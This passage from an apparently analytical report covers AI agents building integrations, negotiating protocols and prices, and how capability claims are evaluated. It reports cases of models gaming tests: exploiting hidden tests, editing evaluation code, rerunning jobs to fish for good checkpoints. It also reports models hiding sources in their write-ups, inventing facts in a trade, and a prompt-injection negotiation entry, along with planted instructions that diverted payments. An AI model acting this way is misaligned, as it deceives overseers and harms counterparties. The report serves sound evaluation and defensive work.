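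Most tests of tool use leave out logging in or simplify it. Shepard and Salimans did not simulate it, and in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test on business software, a separate program supplies the credentials. In practice, integrations often break because of problems with access. *ContractBench* (2026) lists some that agents face on real services, including session tokens and download links that expire, limits on how often an agent may call a service, and messages with a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if a single character changes. An agent can break its own connection by pausing to think or by tidying up a long string of characters. Agents can learn to handle these problems, and the error messages are clear, so better models will probably master them sooner than they learn to follow unwritten rules.

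A real interface is also much bigger than a test scenario. GitHub's has more than 900 operations, according to *DADL* (2026), and describing just 200 of them takes tens of thousands of tokens. *DADL* proposes a standard file in which a company describes each interface once, for all its agents. The file has to cover five ways of logging in and four ways of fetching long lists page by page. It also has a place for hints, which are facts about the interface that people at the company know but the documentation may omit.

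The hints are the most informative part for the hotel. They are a sensible way to give an agent business rules, but somebody has to know each rule and write it down. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could discover such a rule by itself. Shepard and Salimans used only written policies, and the prompt told the agent to look for them. *AgentScript-Eval*, where programs ran but often did the wrong thing, came closer to testing this, but its agents could see the grading checks.

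### Keeping an adapter alive

Suppose the agent writes a correct adapter on Monday. On Friday, Booking.com changes something.

If the change makes the adapter crash, recovery is fairly straightforward. *Autonomous Interoperability*, from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute where Falcão's team works, describes a system that asks the model for an improved version after a crash. It also retries when a direct conversion doesn't produce valid data. The institute says an adapter may need to be regenerated when the input format changes significantly or when new optional information appears. But a new optional field doesn't cause a crash, so it has to be detected another way. Cloudbeds' four newer price fields, for example, are optional, and an adapter written before they existed would ignore them.

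A change in what a field means is worse, because Larsen and Moghaddam's system would not detect it. The system stores each adapter under a fingerprint computed from the two schemas and reuses the adapter as long as the fingerprint matches. If Booking.com started including a cleaning fee in its base price without changing the schema, the fingerprint would stay the same and the old adapter would keep running. Even a change to the schema would go unnoticed until someone updated the registered copy. Larsen and Moghaddam leave tracking such changes to future work.

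There is little published evidence from production on whether agents can build working integrations. Companies run agents against business systems every day, but in the arrangement *DADL* describes, the agents use connections that an organisation has written and maintains. This is evidence only that agents can use existing integrations.

Digibee's *What it took to make an LLM build enterprise integrations* (2026) compares a model's integration workflow with one that experts had built, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.17 in February. Its workflow was narrowly "functional", but it ignored good practice and its structure was too simple. The score itself means little, because Digibee calls the test deliberately unfair and sells a product that it says does better. Software maintainers had similar complaints when they rejected about half of the AI-written code that had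 passed its tests. Structure matters more for an integration than for a one-off script because a person or an agent will have to repair it.

Neither integration experiment followed an adapter over time, so its survival can only be roughly estimated. Suppose the hotel's two partners make eight changes a year that affect the link, and an unsupervised agent repairs each one correctly 90% of the time. The link then has a 43% chance of getting through the year without a bad repair. At 99% per repair, the chance is 92%. Both repair rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that repairs are independent. *Multi-step SWE* suggests they would not be, because agents rarely completed a whole series of changes to their own code.

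The same numbers look much better if an engineer checks the repairs. If the engineer reviews eight a year and corrects the one that is wrong, the hotel pays for perhaps a few days of work instead of the weeks it would take to build and maintain the link by hand. That would make many connections worthwhile that are now too expensive, which is the economic half of Marro and Torr's argument. Their claim that the engineer can be removed depends on how many repairs look right but are wrong, which nobody has counted yet.

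## Whether agents can negotiate with other agents

An agent's success at protocol negotiation is not evidence that it can bargain well, or vice versa. Suppose a hotel and a travel agency use agents to agree on a format for prices, which is protocol negotiation, and to bargain over the agency's commission. Both businesses lose if either side misreads a price, but any extra commission the agency wins comes from the hotel. The hotel's agent might write a clear message format and then concede too much commission, or secure a low commission but leave a price field ambiguous.

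### A format agreed in conversation

The founding demonstration of protocol negotiation between language models is Agora, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) described in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Two of its authors, Marro and Torr, later made the case for universal adapters. In Agora, agents use ordinary language for rare requests and switch to a fixed format once a request becomes routine. For the hotel, it would work like this:

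1. The agency's agent asks in English whether the hotel has a double room on 3 May, and at what price. The hotel's agent uses its model to read the question, look up the answer and reply in English.
2. After several similar requests, one agent proposes a format. The two exchange messages until they agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each request and reply must contain.
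3. The agents identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing one character changes the hash, so each side can check that it has the right version without a central registry.
4. Each agent's model writes a program for its own side. The agency's program now sends the hash, a link to the document and the request, and the hotel's program answers. Neither model has to run.
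5. If the hotel's agent can't use the protocol, it rejects the message. If a program fails unexpectedly, the agents go back to English.

Marro and colleagues first tried this with two agents, one managing bookings for guided tours of London and the other supplying weather forecasts. The agents ran on Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o, both long out of date. They agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and the reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four weather conditions.

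The document specifies the units but defines the temperature only as the "predicted temperature for that day", so one program could send the day's high and the other could treat it as the average. The return to English would not catch this mismatch, because neither program would fail. A price field that doesn't specify whether tax is included has the same problem.

### What the savings measure

The agents spent $0.043 negotiating the weather protocol and writing the programs, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the finished programs costs almost nothing, the agents recover the set-up cost after $0.043/0.020 = 2.15$ exchanges, so they save money from the third use.

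Marro and colleagues then built a network of 100 agents. Fifteen offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery, and 85 acted as assistants with requests to fulfil. A thousand requests cost $36.23 when the agents always used English and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. Negotiation accounted for only 6% of the $7.67, partly because agents could reuse protocols that others had agreed on. More than half of the $7.67 still paid for conversations in English. The saving depends on repetition, and the researchers had a few assistants send far more requests than the rest.

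The researchers also set up many other parts of the experiment by hand. They created the links between agents, so the taxi service already knew which agent had traffic data, though not what format it used. They chose the services' models after preliminary tests. They also set when an assistant would look for an existing protocol (after three exchanges) or negotiate a new one (after five). Some of the tools only simulated actions such as sending a taxi, and every task needed only one round of communication.

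Within those limits, the agents worked out formats without human help, and some formed chains. For example, a restaurant's agent would ask a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service would check the traffic. But the main comparison was of cost, so it could have shown the same savings even if the agents had returned the wrong price every time.

### One description, two programs

Agora needs the two sides' programs to behave alike even though different models may have written them. Emilov (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft. In Emilov's system, each protocol document includes examples that pair an input with the correct output, and an agent discards any program that gets one wrong. Agora makes such examples optional.

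Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) wrote programs for four protocols. The simplest echoes a message, and the hardest reassembles a file sent in parts and checks that it arrived intact. Emilov connected the programs to each other, sent them normal and deliberately awkward messages, and compared their behaviour. When a person had written the document, all 360 programs passed the worked examples and behaved like a handwritten reference program, including in situations the examples did not cover.

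In the harder test, the models wrote the documents too, 720 in all. The same model then wrote two programs from each document, and a different model wrote a third. Between 84% and 89% of the programs loaded and passed their examples, depending on the model and its settings. The table shows how often pairs of programs behaved alike.

| Protocol | Both programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
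|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

The models could implement a careful specification, but on the hardest protocol they wrote specifications that other models usually interpreted differently. The hotel and the agency may well use different models, and a link that handles holds, changes and cancellations is probably closer in complexity to a file transfer protocol than to an echo protocol. All three models came from Anthropic, so models from two companies might agree even less often. Newer models might write more precise specifications.

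Matching programs may also share an error. Some pairs were hardly independent, since only 3% of pairs differed in their source code for certain protocols and settings. Emilov also wrote the reference programs and the test messages, so they cover only the problems Emilov anticipated.

Worked examples would still help the hotel. If the protocol document contained one Dutch booking and one American booking, each with the correct Rate of £167.21, either side could reject a program that mishandled tax. But someone would have to know to include the American booking.

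### What the standards leave open

Several standards now cover parts of this exchange. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), announced in April 2025, gives agents a common way to find and call each other. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an Agent Card, at a predictable web address. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol does a similar job with ordinary web requests. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's payment protocol for agents adds cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases. The Agent Network Protocol is closer to Agora because its agents can negotiate a format, but Emilov notes that it provides nothing for checking the resulting code.

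The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has also taken up the subject. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), an approved request for a meeting to form a working group, proposes work on long-lived sessions, agents' identities and access tokens limited to specific operations. Such a token could stop the agency's agent from cancelling other companies' bookings, but not the hotel's agent from agreeing to a poor commission it was authorized to accept.

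A standard can establish who is calling, how the message travels and what the caller may do. The two agents, or the people behind them, still have to settle what "price" includes, whether a hold takes rooms off sale, and what terms are worth accepting.

A standard can still improve bargaining by keeping binding offers separate from conversation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better results from structured protocols than from letting agents "chat it out". Structure can also change how the gains are split. In one experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) limited agents to numerical offers, and the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when both sides used GPT-5-mini.

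### Nearly every deal closes

Bargaining experiments usually measure surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. Suppose the hotel would pay a commission of up to 18% and the agency would accept as little as 12%. The surplus is six percentage points, and if they settle on a commission of $c$, the hotel's share is:

$$\text{hotel's share} = \frac{18 - c}{18 - 12}$$

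A 15% commission splits the surplus evenly. At 13%, the hotel gets five sixths of it.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a friendly, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model worded the program's messages but did not influence its offers. Because every model faced the same program, their scores are directly comparable, but a program with fixed rules may be easier or harder to bargain with than a real agency's agent.

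The last column of the table applies each model's average share to the hotel's commission. The bottom row shows a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

| Agent (May 2026) | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of surplus in those deals | Equivalent commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 14.0% |
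| Gemma-4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 15.8% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 15.7% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal. Deal rates therefore no longer distinguish good negotiators from mediocre ones, but the price differences still matter. If the hotel took 1,000 one-night bookings a month through the agency at £167.21 each, the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would come to about £20,000 a year.

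Agents also close nearly every deal when both sides are language models. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. In the main experiment, where each model faced a copy of itself, agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit. They took about three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25.

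### The price of a weaker agent

The clearest evidence from trading real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack channels for a week, without human approval. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

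Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

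The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the Opus users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. A hotel might likewise not know that its agent had bargained badly, since it would see the commission it paid but not the one it could have had.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of real products, from electronics to houses. Their baseline used DeepSeek-R1 as both buyer and seller, and they then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more than in the baseline, and weaker sellers accepted prices 7 to 14% lower. These are percentages of the whole price, so the sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage. All these models are now obsolete, and the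 comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

A better model doesn't always get a better deal when the two sides use models from different suppliers. Liang and Xu found that it did within OpenAI's range, where a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, compared with 35.2% for a buyer using GPT-5-mini. But Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models. Qwen models seem to favour the buyer, who averaged 70% of the surplus when both sides used the same Qwen model, compared with 50% for Google's models and 40% for OpenAI's. The hotel would do well to test a model in the role it will play.

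How people instruct an agent may matter as much as which model they choose, though the evidence conflicts. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In its competition, 253 entrants wrote prompts for about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but got less from each, while agents with dominant prompts got more from the deals they made. The best all-round entry had its agent prepare in detail before bargaining and reached agreement 81% of the time.

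The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's employees gave their preferences in interviews of less than ten minutes, while the competition's entrants spent days refining whole prompts. A weak model may also depend more on its prompt.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the split of the surplus depended most on the patience that the prompt assigned to each side, meaning how much value a deal lost with each extra round. Patience explained 90% of the variation that the design produced. But the researchers told both agents both sides' true figures, whereas a real hotel that instructed its agent to be patient couldn't make the agency's agent believe that it was patient.

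### Broken limits and planted instructions

An agent that gets a good price on average can occasionally agree to a deal its owner has forbidden. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers a budget and told sellers not to sell below wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. OpenAI's o3, one of the best bargainers in the study, went over budget in 2.7%. Some weaker buyers paid more than the listed retail price, often after revealing a generous budget when the seller asked.

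Newer models are much better at rejecting loss-making contracts. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the top tier never did. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check essential for models below the middle tier. The hotel could add one whatever model it used, since a program that rejects any commission above 18% takes a few lines of code and does not depend on the model's judgement.

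Deliberate manipulation is harder to guard against. The entry that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages for the other agent to follow. It got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. Its opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with, and it lost the overall prize as a result, but a company making a one-off deal might not care how the other side rates its agent.

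Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested manipulation in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, asked questions, received proposals and paid. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions. Planted instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tricks but was sometimes vulnerable to the strongest planted instructions. All of these models have since been replaced, and attackers have also had time to improve.

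Agents in the market did more choosing than haggling, but they showed a weakness that would undermine any bargaining. They chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than a better offer did. An agency whose agent behaved like this would pay too much for rooms, and a hotel would gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

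Agents may also make claims that their owners can't back up. In *Project Deal*, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog invented a recent house move and a new chair. The outing went ahead without harm, but an agent that invented 20 free rooms would be a bigger problem. Anthropic cites the made-up details as a reason to add safeguards before using such a system outside an experiment.

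### Whether the three trends predict negotiating skill

If better few-shot learning carried over to bargaining, agents should read an opponent more accurately as a negotiation goes on, because each offer serves as an example of how that opponent behaves. *TERMS-Bench* asked models after every round to estimate the opponent's price limit, urgency and stance. For every frontier model, the error in these estimates stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. Most of the error came from misjudging the stance, which may be hard to infer from so few offers.

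Better estimates might not have helped much anyway. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best estimate the evidence allowed, it closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy. When they told it the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance, the gap disappeared. The model could evidently use facts but not probabilities, and the hotel's agent will rarely know the agency's true limit.

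A ten-round negotiation fits easily in any current context window, so context length should matter little. Claude Opus 4.6 beat its successor, Opus 4.7, both at bargaining and at finding passages in long texts, but the second result can't explain the first when the negotiations are this short. More information even hurt customers in the Microsoft market. When their agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra options brought in more poor early proposals, which the agents then accepted.

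Progress in tool use probably explains why agents now make valid offers and close deals. In *TERMS-Bench*, no model broke the rules of the negotiation in more than about 2% of episodes. But models that followed the rules equally well got very different shares of the surplus, so progress in tool use doesn't explain the differences in price.

General capability predicts negotiating success better than any of the three trends, at least among weaker models. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Among strong models, results track capability much less closely. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 as expected, but the small Gemma-4 31B beat both.

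None of these bargaining experiments included GPT-6 or the Claude 5 models. Running them through the same 1,800 *TERMS-Bench* negotiations would show whether bargaining has improved along with mathematics and coding. The hotel would need another test, because only the employees who swapped their belongings had to carry out what the agents agreed. A researcher could have two agents negotiate the commission and a one-day hold on ten rooms, have each write its own side of the link, and count the deal as a success only if the ten rooms went off sale.

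## How to tell a demonstrated capability from an extrapolated one

A claim about an agent is easier to check when it names a definite outcome, such as a deal that takes ten rooms off sale, but many claims are vaguer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna, meaning it refined the model after its initial training, from a fairly underspecified prompt. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Sol had failed to invent a post-training method as good as a recent human one. People could cite either result when arguing about whether AI "can do AI research", but the two don't conflict, because running a training job and inventing a training method are different abilities.

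A reader can take any claim about agents through eight steps:

1. State the ability and what counts as a pass.
2. Check that the test material was absent from the model's training.
3. Grade the work by running it, not by reading the agent's account of it.
4. Repeat the runs and report the spread.
5. Record the human help and the elicitation.
6. Vary the interface and test again.
7. Name the transfer assumption that links the test to the claim.
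8. Register a dated forecast that can fail.

Steps 1 to 6 establish what agents have done and under what conditions. Steps 7 and 8 address how far the claim goes beyond that.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

A pass condition has to specify which methods are allowed as well as which result is right. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. The model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

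| Rule for runs with cheating | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. All three come from the same runs, so quoting one without its rule leaves out most of the information.

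Grading by execution means running what the agent built and checking the effect. This is necessary because agents often report success after failing, as they did in Zapier's tests, but it isn't enough if the agent can tamper with the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites agents that modified the evaluation code to report success regardless of how they performed. Examiners therefore need to keep the final checks out of the agent's reach and read the logs of some successful runs as well as the failures. For the hotel, the examiner would look up each price in Cloudbeds through an account the agent can't use.

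### A training method the models had not seen

A model that has seen the answer during training can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that shows how to avoid contamination and what happens when it recurs.

Epoch AI chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

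On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its score came from steps outside the task. With those steps excluded and training times made comparable, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished writing up the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, but the logs showed it searching the starting code for that name. Without the logs, its score would have looked like evidence of faster progress in inventing methods. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the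 attempt after several experiments with discouraging results. Neither model matched the original paper, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

One paper is a small sample, and the score of 15% might have been 0% or 60% with a different invention. The result is also weak evidence about research with a well-defined target. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to reduce the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy, and Fable 5 did best.

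Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they rely on partial checks. They can compare the date of the test material with the date when training data collection ended. They can ask the model about the material without supplying it, although a model may fail to recall something on request and still use it later. They can also search the logs for names the agent used but could not have learned during the task. The safest method is to write the test after the model's release and keep it offline.

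Contamination can happen without any copying. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that the topic of each was public. A company could have raised its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. The hotel example has a similar problem, since the documentation for Cloudbeds and Booking.com is online. Linking those two systems is weaker evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar ones than linking two private systems would be.

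### Ten tries at a method that does nothing

Both models in Epoch AI's study, Fable 5 and Sol, inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training jobs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its reruns out.

Suppose a method has no effect, and repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above it. A reader who sees only the best score would think the method worked. Reporting the number of runs, their average and their spread would let the reader see that chance could explain the score.

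Repeats of one task are also less informative than they seem. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, who re-analysed METR's public data in October 2026, calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. When runs on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ of them carry about as much information about the average success rate as this many independent runs:

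$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.7$ (an invented figure), 20 runs on each of three pairs of booking systems give about as much information as four independent runs. Three runs on each of 20 pairs also total 60 runs, but give as much information as 25 independent ones. Even 20 pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent linked 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 70% to 97%.

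### When a weak test hides an ability

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, where a model seems to lack an ability it already has. A test may give the agent too little time, too few tokens, an old model or a poor harness, and evaluators may then report that "AI" can't do the job.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a model's token budget affects its results. They gave models released between 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than usual, let them summarise earlier work when the context filled up, and allowed repeated submissions. They ran each task five times in each condition.

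| Benchmark | Usual token budget, at most | Extended budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The software tests already used large token budgets, so a low score on an integration test with the same budget would probably not be due to a shortage of tokens. Newer models scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss more of the progress with each generation.

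McFadyen and colleagues also used a simple check for whether a budget was large enough. If $y$ is the score and $B$ the largest budget tested, the remaining growth is:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The quantity $g$ estimates how many percentage points another tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. A curve was treated as flat when $g$ was below one. If an agent linked 40% of booking systems with five million tokens and 46% with ten million, $g$ would be about 20, so 46% could not be considered the agent's limit.

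Generous elicitation can mislead too. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A score based on the best of several submissions isn't useful to someone who can't tell which one is correct.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. In MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of ARC reasoning tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old steps instead of deleting them. The model also produced a sixth as many tokens. ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses had a similar effect on GPT-6 Astra.

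It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the harness. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature report, describes a Princeton-led study in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' own authors graded the results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently.

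Some experts told Nature that a stricter harness would fix some of the agent's failures, and they may be right. A bigger budget alone would not have helped, because the agent left much of its time and compute unused. The researchers also saw the same kinds of failure with a second model in a second harness. This makes it more likely that the models themselves are limited, but doesn't prove it, because both harnesses could share a weakness.

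This error is common in published research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models about ten points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Many of the test dates were guesses, and in papers that stated the date, the median gap was 3.5 points. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

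Small handicaps can compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and act independently, about 39% of it remains ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact, and they don't claim that any particular finding would change with a better model.

A useful record includes the model's exact version, the date, the reasoning setting, the tools, the time and token limits, the number of attempts allowed, and how the harness was tuned. METR tunes its harness on a small, separate set of tasks to avoid fitting it to the tasks it will score.

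Human help belongs in the same record, and the amount of help can be misleading because one decision can be most of the job. Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work with Claude, but that percentage doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. An engineer who tells the hotel's agent only that Rate includes tax has still given it the answer to the hardest question in the test.

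### Changing names and changing meanings

Changing the interface helps show whether an agent has read the documentation or remembered it. Two kinds of change are useful, and a good agent should react to them in opposite ways.

The agent's answer should change only when the meaning of a field changes. If the examiner renames Rate to "Amount 1" and moves it down the page but leaves its definition alone, the agent should still send £167.21. An agent that fails was relying on the name. The two versions of Rate in the invented booking system differ in meaning, so if the documentation now defines Rate as excluding tax, the agent should send £153.40.

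The size of the drop from familiar to altered systems also matters. If an agent links 18 of 20 familiar systems and 17 of 20 altered ones, its ability probably extends to other systems with complete documentation. If it links only 6 of the altered ones, the claim should be limited to the familiar versions. Neither result shows whether the agent can handle rules that nobody has written down.

### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

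A careful test can still measure something other than the claimed ability. METR's chart uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for how hard it is for AI, so its construct validity depends on how closely the two are related. Nguyen and Fithian examined this relationship in the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

They started from a version of METR's method in which model $j$ has ability $\alpha_j$ and succeeds with probability $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

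$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, $\beta$, whether the time goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, which could bend or flatten but never fall.

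They then put the spline inside an item response model, like the one that Ge and colleagues used to predict results on coding tasks. Each task $i$ gets its own difficulty $\theta_i$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + u_i + e_i$$

The spline $f$ gives the typical difficulty of tasks of that length. The term $u_i$ lets related tasks be harder or easier as a group, and $e_i$ accounts for differences specific to one task. The model also allows for repeated runs that tend to agree.

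The spline was close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was real by withholding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Their two versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was small enough to be due to chance. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

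An invented example shows how a flat stretch can affect a forecast. Suppose ability grows steadily, fast enough to double the horizon every six months on most of the scale. Going from 2 to 30 minutes, however, takes only as much added ability as one ordinary doubling. In month 18, a forecaster draws a straight line through the first and latest points on a logarithmic chart.

| Month | Actual horizon | Forecaster's line |
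|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 36 | 4 hours | 30 hours |

The line is more than seven times too high by month 36, although ability never slowed down. A forecaster who used only months 12 and 18 would predict nearly 1,700 hours.

METR's chart doesn't show such a jump, because its method assumes that no flat stretch exists. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of general ability, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The steady line on METR's chart therefore probably reflects steady growth in ability. But reading that growth as minutes and hours works only where the conversion from difficulty to human time is right.

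Nobody knows how gains in ability translate into gains in task length for long tasks. METR's 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, and METR measured human times for only a few of the longest. Nguyen and Fithian think the curve relating ability to task length could plausibly become unusually flat or steep beyond a day. On METR's recent trend, the length of task that agents can complete would grow from 27 hours to a month of work by September 2027. That date would move to June 2028 if each doubling beyond 27 hours took twice as large a gain in ability, or to April 2027 if it took half as large a gain.

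Other forecasts rely on the same assumption. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a straight-line conversion on METR's tasks, then uses it to estimate human completion times for benchmarks that have none. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* raises a separate doubt about whether the data can determine the shape of the trend over time.

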